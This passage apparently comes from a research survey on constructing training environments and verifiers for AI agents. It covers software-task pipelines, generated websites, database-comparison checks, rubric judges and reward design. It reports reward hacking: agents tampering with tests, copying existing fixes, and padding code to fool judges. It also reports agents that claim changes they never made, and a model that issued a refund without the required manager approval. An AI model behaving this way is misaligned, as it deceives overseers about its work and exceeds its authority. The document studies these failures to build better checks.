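A task can pass both checks and still have a weak verifier. The five tests that Shen and colleagues show all read the report without running the program. An agent could count the events itself, write the five lines of the report and pass without fixing the program. Because the instruction asks for a working program, that pass would be a false positive.

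Writing the instruction involves a trade-off between difficulty and fairness. The draft listed the month bug in notes for the builder only, but the final instruction states that months must count from one, which makes the bug easier to find. Leaving this out would have made the task harder, but the verifier might then have penalised agents for breaking a rule they had not been given.

### Building from real code changes

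The largest pipelines start from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. A pull request that responds to a reported problem already contains most of an environment. The problem report becomes the instruction, the code change becomes the reference solution, and the submitted tests form the basis of the verifier.

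The pipeline, which the Qwen team at Alibaba developed, has five stages:

1. A program starts with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. It removes very large changes and those without tests, and favours those linked to a problem report. About a million remain.
2. A language model separates each change into the repair and its tests.
3. A building agent installs the project in a container and writes a script that runs the tests. It can switch the project between its faulty and repaired versions.
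4. A program runs the script on both versions. The script must fail on the faulty one and pass on the repaired one. Otherwise, the agent sees the result and tries again, within a limit of about 100 turns.
5. While the agent works, another model check rejects scripts that only search the source files for the text of the repair, without running the code.

Retries in the fourth stage raised the success rate on a held-out sample from 82.6% to 94%. The success rate over the full set of candidates was 75.9%, which yielded 717,122 environments. The team added 90,571 more from pull requests that had no problem report, using the pull requests' titles and descriptions as instructions. The total of 807,693 is about one environment for every 41 pull requests the team started with.

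The fifth stage matters because a text search can tell the two versions apart perfectly and still be useless as a verifier. It would reject a correct repair that was written differently and accept a broken one that contained the expected words. In a test on 320 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4 produced scripts that distinguished the versions for 85.6% of them, but only 75.6% also ran the code properly. The Qwen team's smaller model reached 78.4%, two more builds than Claude Opus 4.5. The Qwen model's success rate was 85% for Python projects and 58% for C and C++, where installation is often more complicated.

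After all five stages, Chen, Zhang and colleagues still found ambiguous instructions, containers that didn't match the stated requirements, and tests that checked something other than the described problem. Even so, reinforcement learning on these environments raised a 30-billion-parameter model from about 32% to a peak of 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software problems in several programming languages. In a separate experiment, another model improved from about 31% to over 46% on the same benchmark after training on 500,000 successful trajectories. A much larger model produced those trajectories, so the gain came partly from learning from that model.

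### Inventing tasks without source material

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks without starting from an existing problem or solution. Its pipeline gives a language model a random combination of task category, complexity and situation, such as a data analyst processing spreadsheets. The model then writes an instruction and a hidden record of the exact file contents and expected results.

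Next, the model writes a container and a set of tests for its starting state. If the container fails them, the model receives the errors and has up to three rounds to correct it. The model then writes the final tests, which must fail before the agent has done anything. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds, so a successful attempt serves in place of a reference solution.

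This last filter removed about half of the tasks that reached it and left 3,255. It confirms that every remaining task has a solution, but it also discards valid tasks that o3 rarely solves. If o3 has a 5% chance of solving a task per attempt, it will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time, and if the chance is 1%, this rises to 85%. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't supply tasks beyond the ability of the model that checks them.

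Training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same pipeline, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gandhi and colleagues write that their tasks resemble competitive programming problems more than the vague requests people make of assistants. They check whether a task can be solved, but not whether it is worth training on.

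### How many environments survive repeated checks

A third basic check is whether repeated runs give the same verdict. Builders can prevent some variation by fixing the contents of the container. *SWE-Hub* (2026), another pipeline for software tasks, ties every task to one exact container image and one standard command for running its tests, so later package updates can't change the task. Tests that depend on timing or a network connection may still vary between runs.

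*Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by Prime Intellect, which sells tools and computing for training agents, describes the company's checks of five public collections of software tasks. The company ran each reference solution in a fresh container and retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tasks from broken ones. For some collections, it also ran a second, independent pass or looked for tasks that the verifier accepted even when no edits had been made.

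| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks after checking | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The checks differed between collections, so the shares don't rank the original builders. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect dropped entire programming languages whose containers were broken. Most of the few tasks lost from R2E-Gym depended on timing or the network.

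Requiring a correct solution to pass its tests twice still leaves many unreliable tasks. If a correct solution passes 90% of the time, it has an 81% chance of passing twice in a row, so most such tasks would be kept. During training, 10% of correct attempts on these tasks would receive no reward.

Running the reference solution also can't show that a verifier is too narrow. Prime Intellect points out that tests taken from a pull request may require the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. The original fix always passes these tests, but an equally good fix with different wording or names may fail.

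### Repairing generated websites

Discarding faulty environments is wasteful when most environments have faults. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 500 small websites with 6,842 tasks, covering areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed from start to finish. The websites averaged 12.4 defects each, including 4.9 that blocked a task.

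The researchers distinguish four kinds of defect. On an airline's website, they might look like this:

- The link to the cancellation page leads nowhere.
- A booking contains placeholder text instead of a date.
- Two pages give different prices for the same ticket.
- The cancellation page has no button for cancelling.

The last kind, a missing control or step, was less common than some others but the most likely to make a task impossible. It is also hard to notice, because each page may look fine on its own.

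The system stores each website as a set of pages, links, database records and tasks, so that programs can inspect how they fit together. It also attaches a rule to every action that changes the database. The rule for pressing "cancel" might allow changes only to the status of one booking and its refund. A language model proposes the change, and a program rejects it if it breaks the rule. Ordinary actions such as scrolling or opening a page run as fixed code.

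The system repairs sites in rounds. Programs check the links and the database, while language models look for contradictions and missing steps. The system first fixes the defects that block other checks or repairs. For example, it restores the link to the cancellation page before it tests the cancellation. It changes only the faulty part and then checks again. After three rounds, 90.7% of tasks had a workable path, and by the end 94.8% did. People who tried the tasks succeeded 91.4% of the time, compared with 36.9% on the unrepaired sites.

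Most of the increase in workable tasks came from the language models. Program checks alone raised the share only to 53.2%, though they took half a minute per website, compared with 18 minutes for the full process.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on the repaired websites, and it succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on websites it hadn't seen. When they left out the check for missing steps, the share of workable training tasks fell to 75.6% and the agent's success rate to 38.5%. With all the repairs in place, rewarding the agent only at the end of a task lowered its success rate to 42.6%. Making more tasks workable and giving frequent feedback therefore had effects of similar size. The agent was a small neural network with under 10 million parameters, not a language model. It had no prior knowledge of how websites normally behave, so training on broken tasks may have harmed it more than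 it would harm an LLM agent.

### Telling a hard task from a faulty one

In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, the Tencent work on gradually harder tasks, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 47,678 terminal environments from public sites and kept 127, about one in 375. An environment had to have a working reference solution, meet a list of quality requirements and be hard for Claude Opus 5, which could pass at most four of eight attempts and had to need at least 30 turns on average. Many of the rejected environments may have worked but been too easy. In *Endless Terminals*, for example, o3 solved about half of the accepted tasks in all 16 attempts, and most of that half would probably be too easy for Claude Opus 5, a much newer model.

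Using a limit on the pass rate to find hard tasks also collects faulty ones. A task with a faulty verifier may have a pass rate of zero, which is well below a limit of four in eight.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible because of a fault, another 50 are valid but have a pass rate of 10%, and agents solve the remaining 900 easily. If each task gets eight attempts, about 22 of the hard but valid tasks will go unsolved by chance, along with all 50 faulty ones. Faulty tasks then make up 70% of the unsolved tasks, though they are only 5% of the collection. With 32 attempts per task, their share of the unsolved tasks rises to 97%, because almost every valid task has at least one success. A stronger model also raises this share, because it solves more of the valid tasks.

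In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen team found this pattern in real software tasks, which it grouped by how often one of its models solved them. A much larger share of the tasks the model never solved were low-quality, while those it often solved were mostly sound. Typical faults included an instruction that relied on a private Slack conversation and a test that required a spelling mistake in the output. A judge model labelled the tasks, so some of the difference could come from its errors on difficult tasks. But training without the low-quality tasks gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third, which suggests that many of the labels were right.

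In one failed task from Shen and colleagues, the agent had to compress a set of project folders and write a report with several totals. The instruction described the totals in ordinary language, but the verifier required a field with the exact name "archived_successfully". GPT-5.4 used "successfully_archived" in all five of its attempts and failed the same two tests each time. The reference solution passed because the agent that wrote it had also written the tests and used the same unstated name in both.

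Asking that agent to check its own instruction for ambiguity didn't help, because it treated its choices as obvious. Shen and colleagues therefore gave the job to a separate model that had not seen how the task was built. For each task that every attempt failed, this model received the instruction, the tests, the records of the attempts and how often each test failed. It removed 94 tasks as faulty, about 2% of the collection, and kept those it considered merely too hard. Identical failures across independent attempts are good evidence of a fault, although agents can also share a weakness.

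A successful attempt by a stronger model is better evidence that a task is possible, provided the verifier is sound. When even the strongest model fails a task, builders have to rely on the reference solution and on a careful reading of the task by a model or a person, and both can miss an unstated requirement.

### Why difficulty has to be measured again

Even a correct measurement of difficulty goes out of date as the learner improves. Suppose the learner passes one task 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training multiplies its odds of success on each by 19. The pass rates rise to 95% and 50%. Before training, about 99% of groups of eight attempts at the first task contain both successes and failures, compared with 34% for the second. After training, these figures are reversed, so a developer who had kept only the first task would have discarded the one that now produces mixed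 results more often.

The same problem arises when a developer reuses a collection for another model. Fan and colleagues argue that a pass rate partly measures the tested model's own weaknesses, because models have learned from different data. They therefore checked their harder tasks with three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual alternative is to test each new model on the tasks before training it, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues did before reinforcement learning. Running eight rollouts in each of their 807,693 environments would take about 6.5 million rollouts per model.

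A builder can rewrite tasks that are too hard or too easy for a model instead of discarding them. Shen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on their tasks, then had another model simplify the ones it failed and extend the ones it usually passed. The median share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed rose from 6% to 38% on the simplified tasks and fell from 83% to 69% on the extended ones. The share moved in the intended direction for 77% of simplified tasks but only 60% of extended ones.

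These figures probably overstate how much control the builder had. A task that scores unusually low in one measurement tends to score higher in the next even if nothing has changed, and an unusually high score tends to fall. Choosing tasks by their scores and then measuring them again would therefore produce some movement in the right direction by itself.

Partial credit makes it less important to match a task's difficulty exactly to the agent's ability. Shen and colleagues set the reward to the share of tests passed, plus 0.2 if all passed. In the Java task, an agent that fixes only the date format produces a report with five lines, the right layout and a total of ten events, but the wrong months. It passes three of the five printed tests and gets 0.6, while a complete repair gets 1.2. Rewards can still differ within a group in which every agent misses the second bug. Across the collection,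 partial credit raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% to 86%. With partial credit, a faulty test can also affect the reward even when the agent doesn't complete the task.

### Real software, replicas and simulations

An agent can practise on a live service, on real software in a container, on a programmed replica or in a simulation run by a language model.

| Type of environment | Main costs | Return to the starting state | Fidelity |
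|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Slow responses, and possible harm from mistakes | Often impossible | Exact, but the service may change during training |
| Real software in a container | Installing each project, then running a container for every attempt | Restart the container | Exact for the software, without its real users or outside services |
| Programmed replica | Writing and repairing the code and data | Restore the database | Limited to what the builder programmed |
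| Model simulation | Training the simulator, then calling it at every step | Start a new conversation | Can contradict itself or invent a result |

The airline in τ-bench is a programmed replica, whose designers left out many situations that a real airline's booking system would contain.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which replaces the environment with a language model. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded steps from real environments. When the agent acts, the model generates reasoning about what would happen and then a description of the next state. Its input includes the history of the attempt and similar recorded examples. At the end of the attempt, it labels the result a success or a failure. The model also takes tasks on which the agent succeeds only some of the time and writes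 new variations of them.

The table shows the percentage success rates of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, on WebShop's shopping tasks, ALFWorld's household tasks and WebArena-Lite's realistic websites.

| Where the agent practised | Steps in the original environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| Simulation | 0 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 12.7 |
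| Simulation, then original environment | 5,000 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 11.2 |

The simulation worked about as well as the original in WebShop and clearly worse in ALFWorld. On WebArena-Lite it did better across three models and two training methods, with 9.1% to 14.5% against 4.8% to 7.3%. These rates are all low, and the paper's text gives them as above 30%, which contradicts its table. The zero in the second row counts only the agent's own steps, since the simulator had learned from steps recorded in the original environments.

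The third row suggests that it is sensible to train agents mostly in a simulation and then briefly in the original environment. Training time on WebArena fell to between a third and a fifth of what practice in the original required. The main risk is that the simulator also assigns the reward. If it failed to record that the agent had cancelled the wrong booking, there would be no database to check against, so it could count the task as a success and the agent would learn from the mistake.

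Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches in their websites, using a language model to propose changes and fixed rules to accept or reject them. It is harder to judge whether a replica or simulation is realistic enough. Li and colleagues note that methods for checking correctness are well established, while research on measuring fidelity, diversity and complexity is still limited.

### Supply and cost in 2026

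As of July 2026, Prime Intellect's collection contains about 365,000 tasks from 23 sources. Other research groups and companies made most of them, and Prime Intellect adapted them to run through one interface. About 198,000 involve software and 28,600 involve a terminal. The other 137,600 are search questions, which come with a scoring method but usually no search tool, so they are not complete environments. The five collections in the table of checked tasks contribute about 34,600 after checking, and the company is still checking others.

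Specialist firms also produce much smaller sets. Snorkel AI's benchmark Senior SWE-Bench has 50 public tasks in which agents investigate and design changes to 12 widely used software projects. Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs worked with the OpenThoughts-Agent team on a benchmark of 100 terminal tasks for comparing agents quickly. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* describes a training set of 2,500 checked office tasks that the company built with NVIDIA for the model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

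Volunteers and freelance programmers build some of the environments. In October 2025, Prime Intellect reported that its bounty and residency programmes had passed 400 environments, just over 80 of them with reviewed implementations. It then committed hundreds of thousands of dollars to further grants. That money also pays for evaluation suites and for reproducing published papers, so dividing it by the number of environments wouldn't give the price of one.

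The clearest published figures are for time and machines. Zhang and colleagues' 18 minutes per website, which excludes the time to generate the sites, comes to 150 hours for all 500, or about 1.3 minutes per task. For real software, the slowest part is often building the containers. *MEnvAgent* (2026) reports that an ordinary local set-up could run only about 10 to 15 builds at once. If each build took 20 minutes and 12 ran together, a million candidates would take more than three years. The team moved to a system that spreads builds over many computers, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave each build its own cloud machine.

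## How an agent's success is checked

Every verifier works from partial evidence, such as the final database without the conversation or the reverse, and its errors depend mostly on what is missing. The table sorts verifiers by their evidence and gives a typical false pass and false fail for each. In most rows, the customer wants to move a Los Angeles flight and cancel a Boston trip. In the fifth, an agent has built the airline's booking website.

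| Evidence | A failure it may accept | A success it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run on the result | The tests look up the two trips, but the agent has also cancelled a third. | A test requires a particular wording in the cancellation note, which the instruction never mentioned. |
| The final database, compared with a target | The agent cancels the trip without asking for consent. | The customer happily agrees to a later flight than the one in the target. |
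| The agent's actions, compared with known correct ones | The actions are right, but the agent tells the customer the wrong refund. | The agent cancels and rebooks the Los Angeles trip at the same cost instead of using the change tool. |
| A rubric that a model applies to the conversation | The agent describes a cancellation in detail but never made it. | The agent rightly refuses a request, and the model marks it down as unhelpful. |
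| Inspection by another agent that uses the product | The inspector cancels a new booking successfully but never tries an old one. | The inspector clicks before the page has loaded and reports a missing button. |
| The user's reactions | The customer thanks the agent for a cancellation that never reached the database. | The customer complains about a refusal that the policy required. |

Developers often combine these kinds of evidence. τ-bench, for example, compares databases and also looks for required facts in the agent's messages.

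### Whether checking has become harder than producing

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's study of rewards for coding agents, argues that these agents can now easily produce complex candidate solutions and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem, although checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. One reason is that people rarely state everything they want, and often notice what they left out only when they see a result that gets it wrong. Training adds to the difficulty, because a model rewarded by an imperfect check learns to exploit the difference between the check and what people wanted.

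The team judges verifiers by three requirements:

- **Scalability:** the verdicts are cheap enough to produce in the quantities that training needs.
- **Faithfulness:** the verdicts reflect what the user actually wanted, not a narrow substitute.
- **Robustness:** the verdicts stay accurate on varied and adversarial attempts, including those of a model that is training against the verifier.

According to the team, most verifiers meet only two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what people want. Model judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them for a training run.

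Some work is easy to check even when it is hard to do. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a formal proof by confirming that each step follows from fixed rules. Finding the proof may take people years, but a computer can usually check it in a tiny fraction of that time, and the check is just as strict when a more capable model writes the proof. A program can check the answer to a Countdown puzzle by evaluating one expression. In an airline customer-service task, comparing the final database with the expected one also takes little computation, however long the conversation was.

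The team supports its view by citing Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. But a developer can ask the agent to supply a proof along with its code. The agent then does the hard work of producing the proof, and the checker only has to check it.

Even when checking is exact, someone still has to decide what to check. A proof assistant could confirm that a booking program never cancels a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after purchase, but not whether the airline meant to count from the reservation or from the payment. The team's argument is therefore strongest where nobody has written down exactly what they want, as with a website's design, and weakest where a formal statement captures it. The study's experiments show the weaker claim that verifiers make many mistakes, but they don't compare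 the effort of producing a piece of work with the effort of checking it.

### Tests, and how the agent came to pass them

Tests taken from real code changes can demand details that the instruction leaves out, and such faulty tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. To find them, the Qwen team built a judge, a model that explores the software project, runs commands and reads the tests. It decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared its verdicts with human labels:

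| Information given to the judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Also some labelled examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Also the original repair | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Precision is the share of the judge's approvals that were right, and recall is the share of good tasks that it approved. The last result for matching tests corresponds to the judge approving 54 tasks, including 41 of the 47 whose tests really matched the instruction. With so few tasks, differences of a few points between versions mean little. About a quarter of the tasks that the judge approved still had tests that didn't match, but filtering with it helped in the training experiment described earlier.

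Tests check the finished code, not how the agent produced it, so the team reviewed the records of a model's training attempts for behaviour that might let it pass without real debugging. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the software around them passed less often than average, which the team credits to its earlier work on securing the environments. Attempts that found an existing solution elsewhere were only 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

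In response, the team added a monitor that examines each attempt's commands, network access and edits, and reduces the reward when it finds signs of a shortcut. *The Verification Horizon* reports the following averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
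| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor looks almost eight points better if judged only by the tests. The rise in clean solutions is harder to interpret because the monitor used in training also classified the solutions, so any shortcut it missed counts as clean. The quality filter's contribution is also unclear. The study's introduction attributes these figures to the filter and the monitor together, but its table only compares training with and without the monitor.

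### Comparing the records an agent leaves behind

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a hotel room away from the lifts. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A check based only on the conversation might count this attempt as a success. ThinkingBox gives the agent a fresh copy of a company's records for every attempt and compares the final records with a target.

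In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used ThinkingBox to test models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal staff support. They also examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models to see how many would have passed a weaker check.

| Weaker check | Failed attempts it would accept |
|---|---|
| The agent finished normally | 84.9% |
| It also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
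| The last tool response also contained no error | 67.2% |

When the researchers compared the databases, they found a wrong value in 78% of the failed attempts, an unwanted extra change in 43% and a missing change in 25%. Some attempts had more than one fault.

An agent can also fail by doing what the customer asks. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room in a $1,450 booking, a change that requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded the difference and marked the request as solved. The traveller would probably have been pleased, but the error shows up when the result is compared with the target database, where the booking is unchanged.

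In 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict does not depend on what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that makes the right change but misstates the refund still passes. In the other 30 tasks, a model also checks one narrow point in the final message, such as whether the agent said that a room preference was not guaranteed. Each task has one acceptable final state, so the designers had to leave out requests with several defensible outcomes.

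The simulated customer can cause false negatives by inventing a detail that sends a competent agent to the wrong record. Li, Ko and colleagues had two models review 19,390 of the customer's replies, and the models flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked, so the true rate is probably lower. Technical faults can also look like an agent's mistakes. The researchers counted model connection errors as failed attempts, but the version of ThinkingBox in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* reports infrastructure failures separately.

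### Changes that nobody asked for

A correct attempt makes the requested changes and no others. Verifiers can check strictly for the requested changes but only loosely for others. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) reports this problem in an audit of both benchmarks, the second of which is a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. For each benchmark, Abrich took runs known to be correct, made one small change to each, reran them and gave them to the official verifier. A separate check of the stored data showed whether the change had taken effect.

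One AppWorld task is to request money from colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests accepted a run that asked one colleague twice, because they matched requests to colleagues without counting the requests. Abrich repeated the last action in 48 tasks, and 39 of these runs passed. In 33 of the 39, the repetition added no new record that the audit could detect. The other six were confirmed false positives, all from two kinds of task, requesting dinner payments and adding songs to a queue. After Abrich added a count to the tests, they rejected all six duplicates and still accepted the six correct runs.

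In WorkArena, the altered runs filled in a form field that the task didn't mention. A script in the page is supposed to record such changes, but the record usually disappears when the agent submits the form. The verifier accepted all 36 altered runs that Abrich could fully check when it was called once after submission, and it caught 16 of 24 when it was called after every field. A repaired copy that stored the record outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs in its test and accepted all 12 correct ones.

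Both verifiers were good at detecting missing and incorrect work. They rejected 252 of 261 such runs, and the other nine were harmless because the form already contained the right value.

Abrich, whose company develops software for checking automated actions, wrote the changes after reading the verifiers' code. The audit therefore proves that the gaps exist but doesn't measure how often agents run into them. Of AppWorld's published 2024 runs, 249 created a payment request, and in 29 of those the agent repeated an identical request. All 29 runs failed, so none passed wrongly.

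Comparing whole databases, as τ-bench and ThinkingBox do, would catch the duplicate request. The designer must then exclude fields that may legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and decide how to handle tasks with several valid outcomes. Stricter checks can also produce more false negatives, which are already common in some benchmarks. Abrich cites an audit by Dong and colleagues, who examined 150 failure verdicts from five computer-use benchmarks and judged 15.3% of them wrong.

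A model judge is not yet a good substitute. In a set of 232 runs with harmful side effects, also cited by Abrich, no judge tested identified the problem in more than 24% of them.

### Checking the actions, and checking the checker

Suppose the airline agent cancels the wrong trip, notices and restores it. The final database may be correct even though the customer has received an alarming email. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, compare actions instead, so their verifier can tell a corrected mistake from a task done right the first time. Their tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps for email, calendars, shopping and so on. For each task, people wrote down the smallest set of changes that completes it. The verifier then works in four steps:

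1. It counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something. The counts must match the known solution, but the agent may look things up as often as it likes.
2. It pairs each required action with one of the agent's. Details such as a booking number must match exactly, while a model compares flexible text such as the body of an email.
3. It confirms that each action came after the ones it depends on. Independent actions may come in any order.
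4. If a task specifies a time, it allows the agent to act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The second and third steps keep the Gaia2 verifier from requiring one fixed sequence of tool calls, a common fault in this kind of check. Microsoft points out that such a requirement would fail an agent for reading a support ticket first or skipping an unnecessary lookup. The verifier still rejects some reasonable alternatives, such as sending the right message through a different messaging app.

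To test their verifier, Froger and colleagues altered the known correct solutions, keeping some valid and making others wrong, so they knew what each verdict should be. For example, the verifier should accept a reworded email but reject one sent to a different person. They note that these tests catch only mistakes the designer has thought of, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what agents really do, so they also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand.

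| Verifier | Agreement with the labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's step-by-step verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| A model given all the actions and criteria at once | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Both verifiers used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. One judged a whole run at once, and nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. The step-by-step verifier did much better by using programs for exact comparisons and the model only for narrow questions about text. With either of two other models, its precision was 98% and its recall 89%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so a good solution outside its rules may also have been labeled a failure.

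### Rubrics and inspecting agents

Many qualities of good work are not recorded in a database. A rubric divides them into criteria that a model can judge one at a time. For *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated customer-support organisation in which experts wrote the criteria for each task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 met all the criteria on fewer than 30% of tasks. Requiring an attempt to meet every criterion makes the result sensitive to even a low error rate in the judge. If a task has ten criteria and the judge has an independent 98% chance of assessing each one correctly, it will fail about 18% of perfect attempts.

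The Qwen team wrote rubrics for web pages, averaging 26 criteria each, on qualities such as function, content and appearance. A judge model scored the pages that eight models made for 671 tasks, using each page's code and screenshots. Its average scores over all the tasks ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when the team compared pairs of individual pages, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a judge that ranks models well over hundreds of pages can judge single pages poorly, which matters because training depends on verdicts about single attempts.

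Models trained against these judges also learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. The team therefore developed a judge that opens the page in a browser, clicks and types according to a plan, and scores recordings of what happens. Models trained with it reached higher test scores, and their code didn't keep growing. In another experiment, the team used the judge to choose the best of four attempts for fine-tuning, which raised a model's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84. To save money, the judge plans all its actions before it starts, so it may fail a working page if an unexpected message covers a button it planned to press.

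To check whole programs written from a description, the team used an evaluator agent that turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The team compared these scores with the results of the projects' original tests, using 104 tasks based on existing projects and up to four versions of each program.

Some early evaluators read the code without running it, some repaired bugs before grading, and some excused failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best version on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but adding still more rules lowered this to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4% with the best instructions.

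Choosing the best of four programs is easier than deciding whether one is good enough. The team treated a score of 8 as good enough, but programs that reached it passed only about 60% of the original tests on average. Some of those tests may have required details missing from the description. Fine-tuning on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had approved gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a random sample of the same size. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 attempts, without using the evaluator, gave 24.8, so collecting more data was a workable alternative to checking it.

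### The user's own reactions

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers because they know best what they wanted. The team collected 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company, and had a model label what each engineer's reply implied about the assistant's previous answer. "No, revert it" is clearly negative, moving straight to a new request suggests approval, and rephrasing the previous request suggests a misunderstanding.

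After the opening requests, 76.6% of users' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People complain more readily than they praise, so a neutral reply may follow anything from excellent work to an unnoticed error. The labels also record whether a complaint was fair, because a user may object to an answer that followed the instructions.

The team trained a model to produce answers like the approved ones more often and answers like the rejected ones less often, and to imitate the neutral ones as usual. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% after imitating every answer equally. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, the rate rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Ignoring the rejected answers made the model worse, apparently because they contained useful material.

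These users were experts who could read the code and notice mistakes. An airline customer can't inspect the booking database and may learn of a missed cancellation only when the refund doesn't arrive. User reactions also come too late to prevent harm, because someone has already received the faulty answer.

### Credit for part of a task

Most of these verifiers can give either one verdict on the whole task or separate verdicts on its parts. ThinkingBox multiplies the results of its checks, each of which is 1 or 0:

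V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

If every check must pass, a single failure makes the reward 0. Averaging the checks instead gives the learner a signal even when no attempt passes every check. In the Java task from Shen and colleagues, for example, an agent earned part of the reward for fixing the first of two bugs. In the airline task, the four checks might be that the Los Angeles flight was moved, the right card was charged, the Boston trip was cancelled and nothing else changed.

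| Attempt | Product of the checks | Average of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Both requests completed | 1 | 1 |
| Los Angeles flight moved, Boston trip left alone | 0 | 0.75 |
| Los Angeles flight moved, wrong trip cancelled | 0 | 0.5 |
| No action | 0 | 0.25 |

Unlike the product, the average gives the second attempt and the last different scores. But it also gives 0.25 to an agent that does nothing and twice that to one that cancels the wrong trip, although the customer might well prefer the agent that does nothing. *ProCredit* (2026), as Abrich describes it, avoids rewarding inaction by giving partial credit only for tests that failed at the start and pass later. A designer could also give harmful changes a negative reward.

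Rewarding intermediate steps carries further risks. If the airline agent earns credit for looking up the customer's profile, it earns less when it finds the booking directly. If it earns credit for every flight search, it can collect rewards by searching without ever changing a booking. Checking for results the customer wants, such as a moved flight, is safer than checking whether the agent took the route the designer expected. Step rewards can still help when designers calibrate them carefully, as in Modecrua and colleagues' experiments on airline tasks.

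Evidence is mixed on whether more detailed scores are more accurate. *The Verification Horizon* favours its evaluator's overall score for a program over the share of checklist items passed, because some items matter more than others. The overall score correlated slightly better with the original tests under the final version of the instructions (0.60 against 0.56), but the share of items passed correlated better under the first three versions.

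### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even a perfect verifier checks only one attempt at a time, and an agent may behave differently on the next. If an agent passes a task 90% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but it has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20.

Li, Ko and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every ThinkingBox task. The table shows five of the 18 models.

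| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

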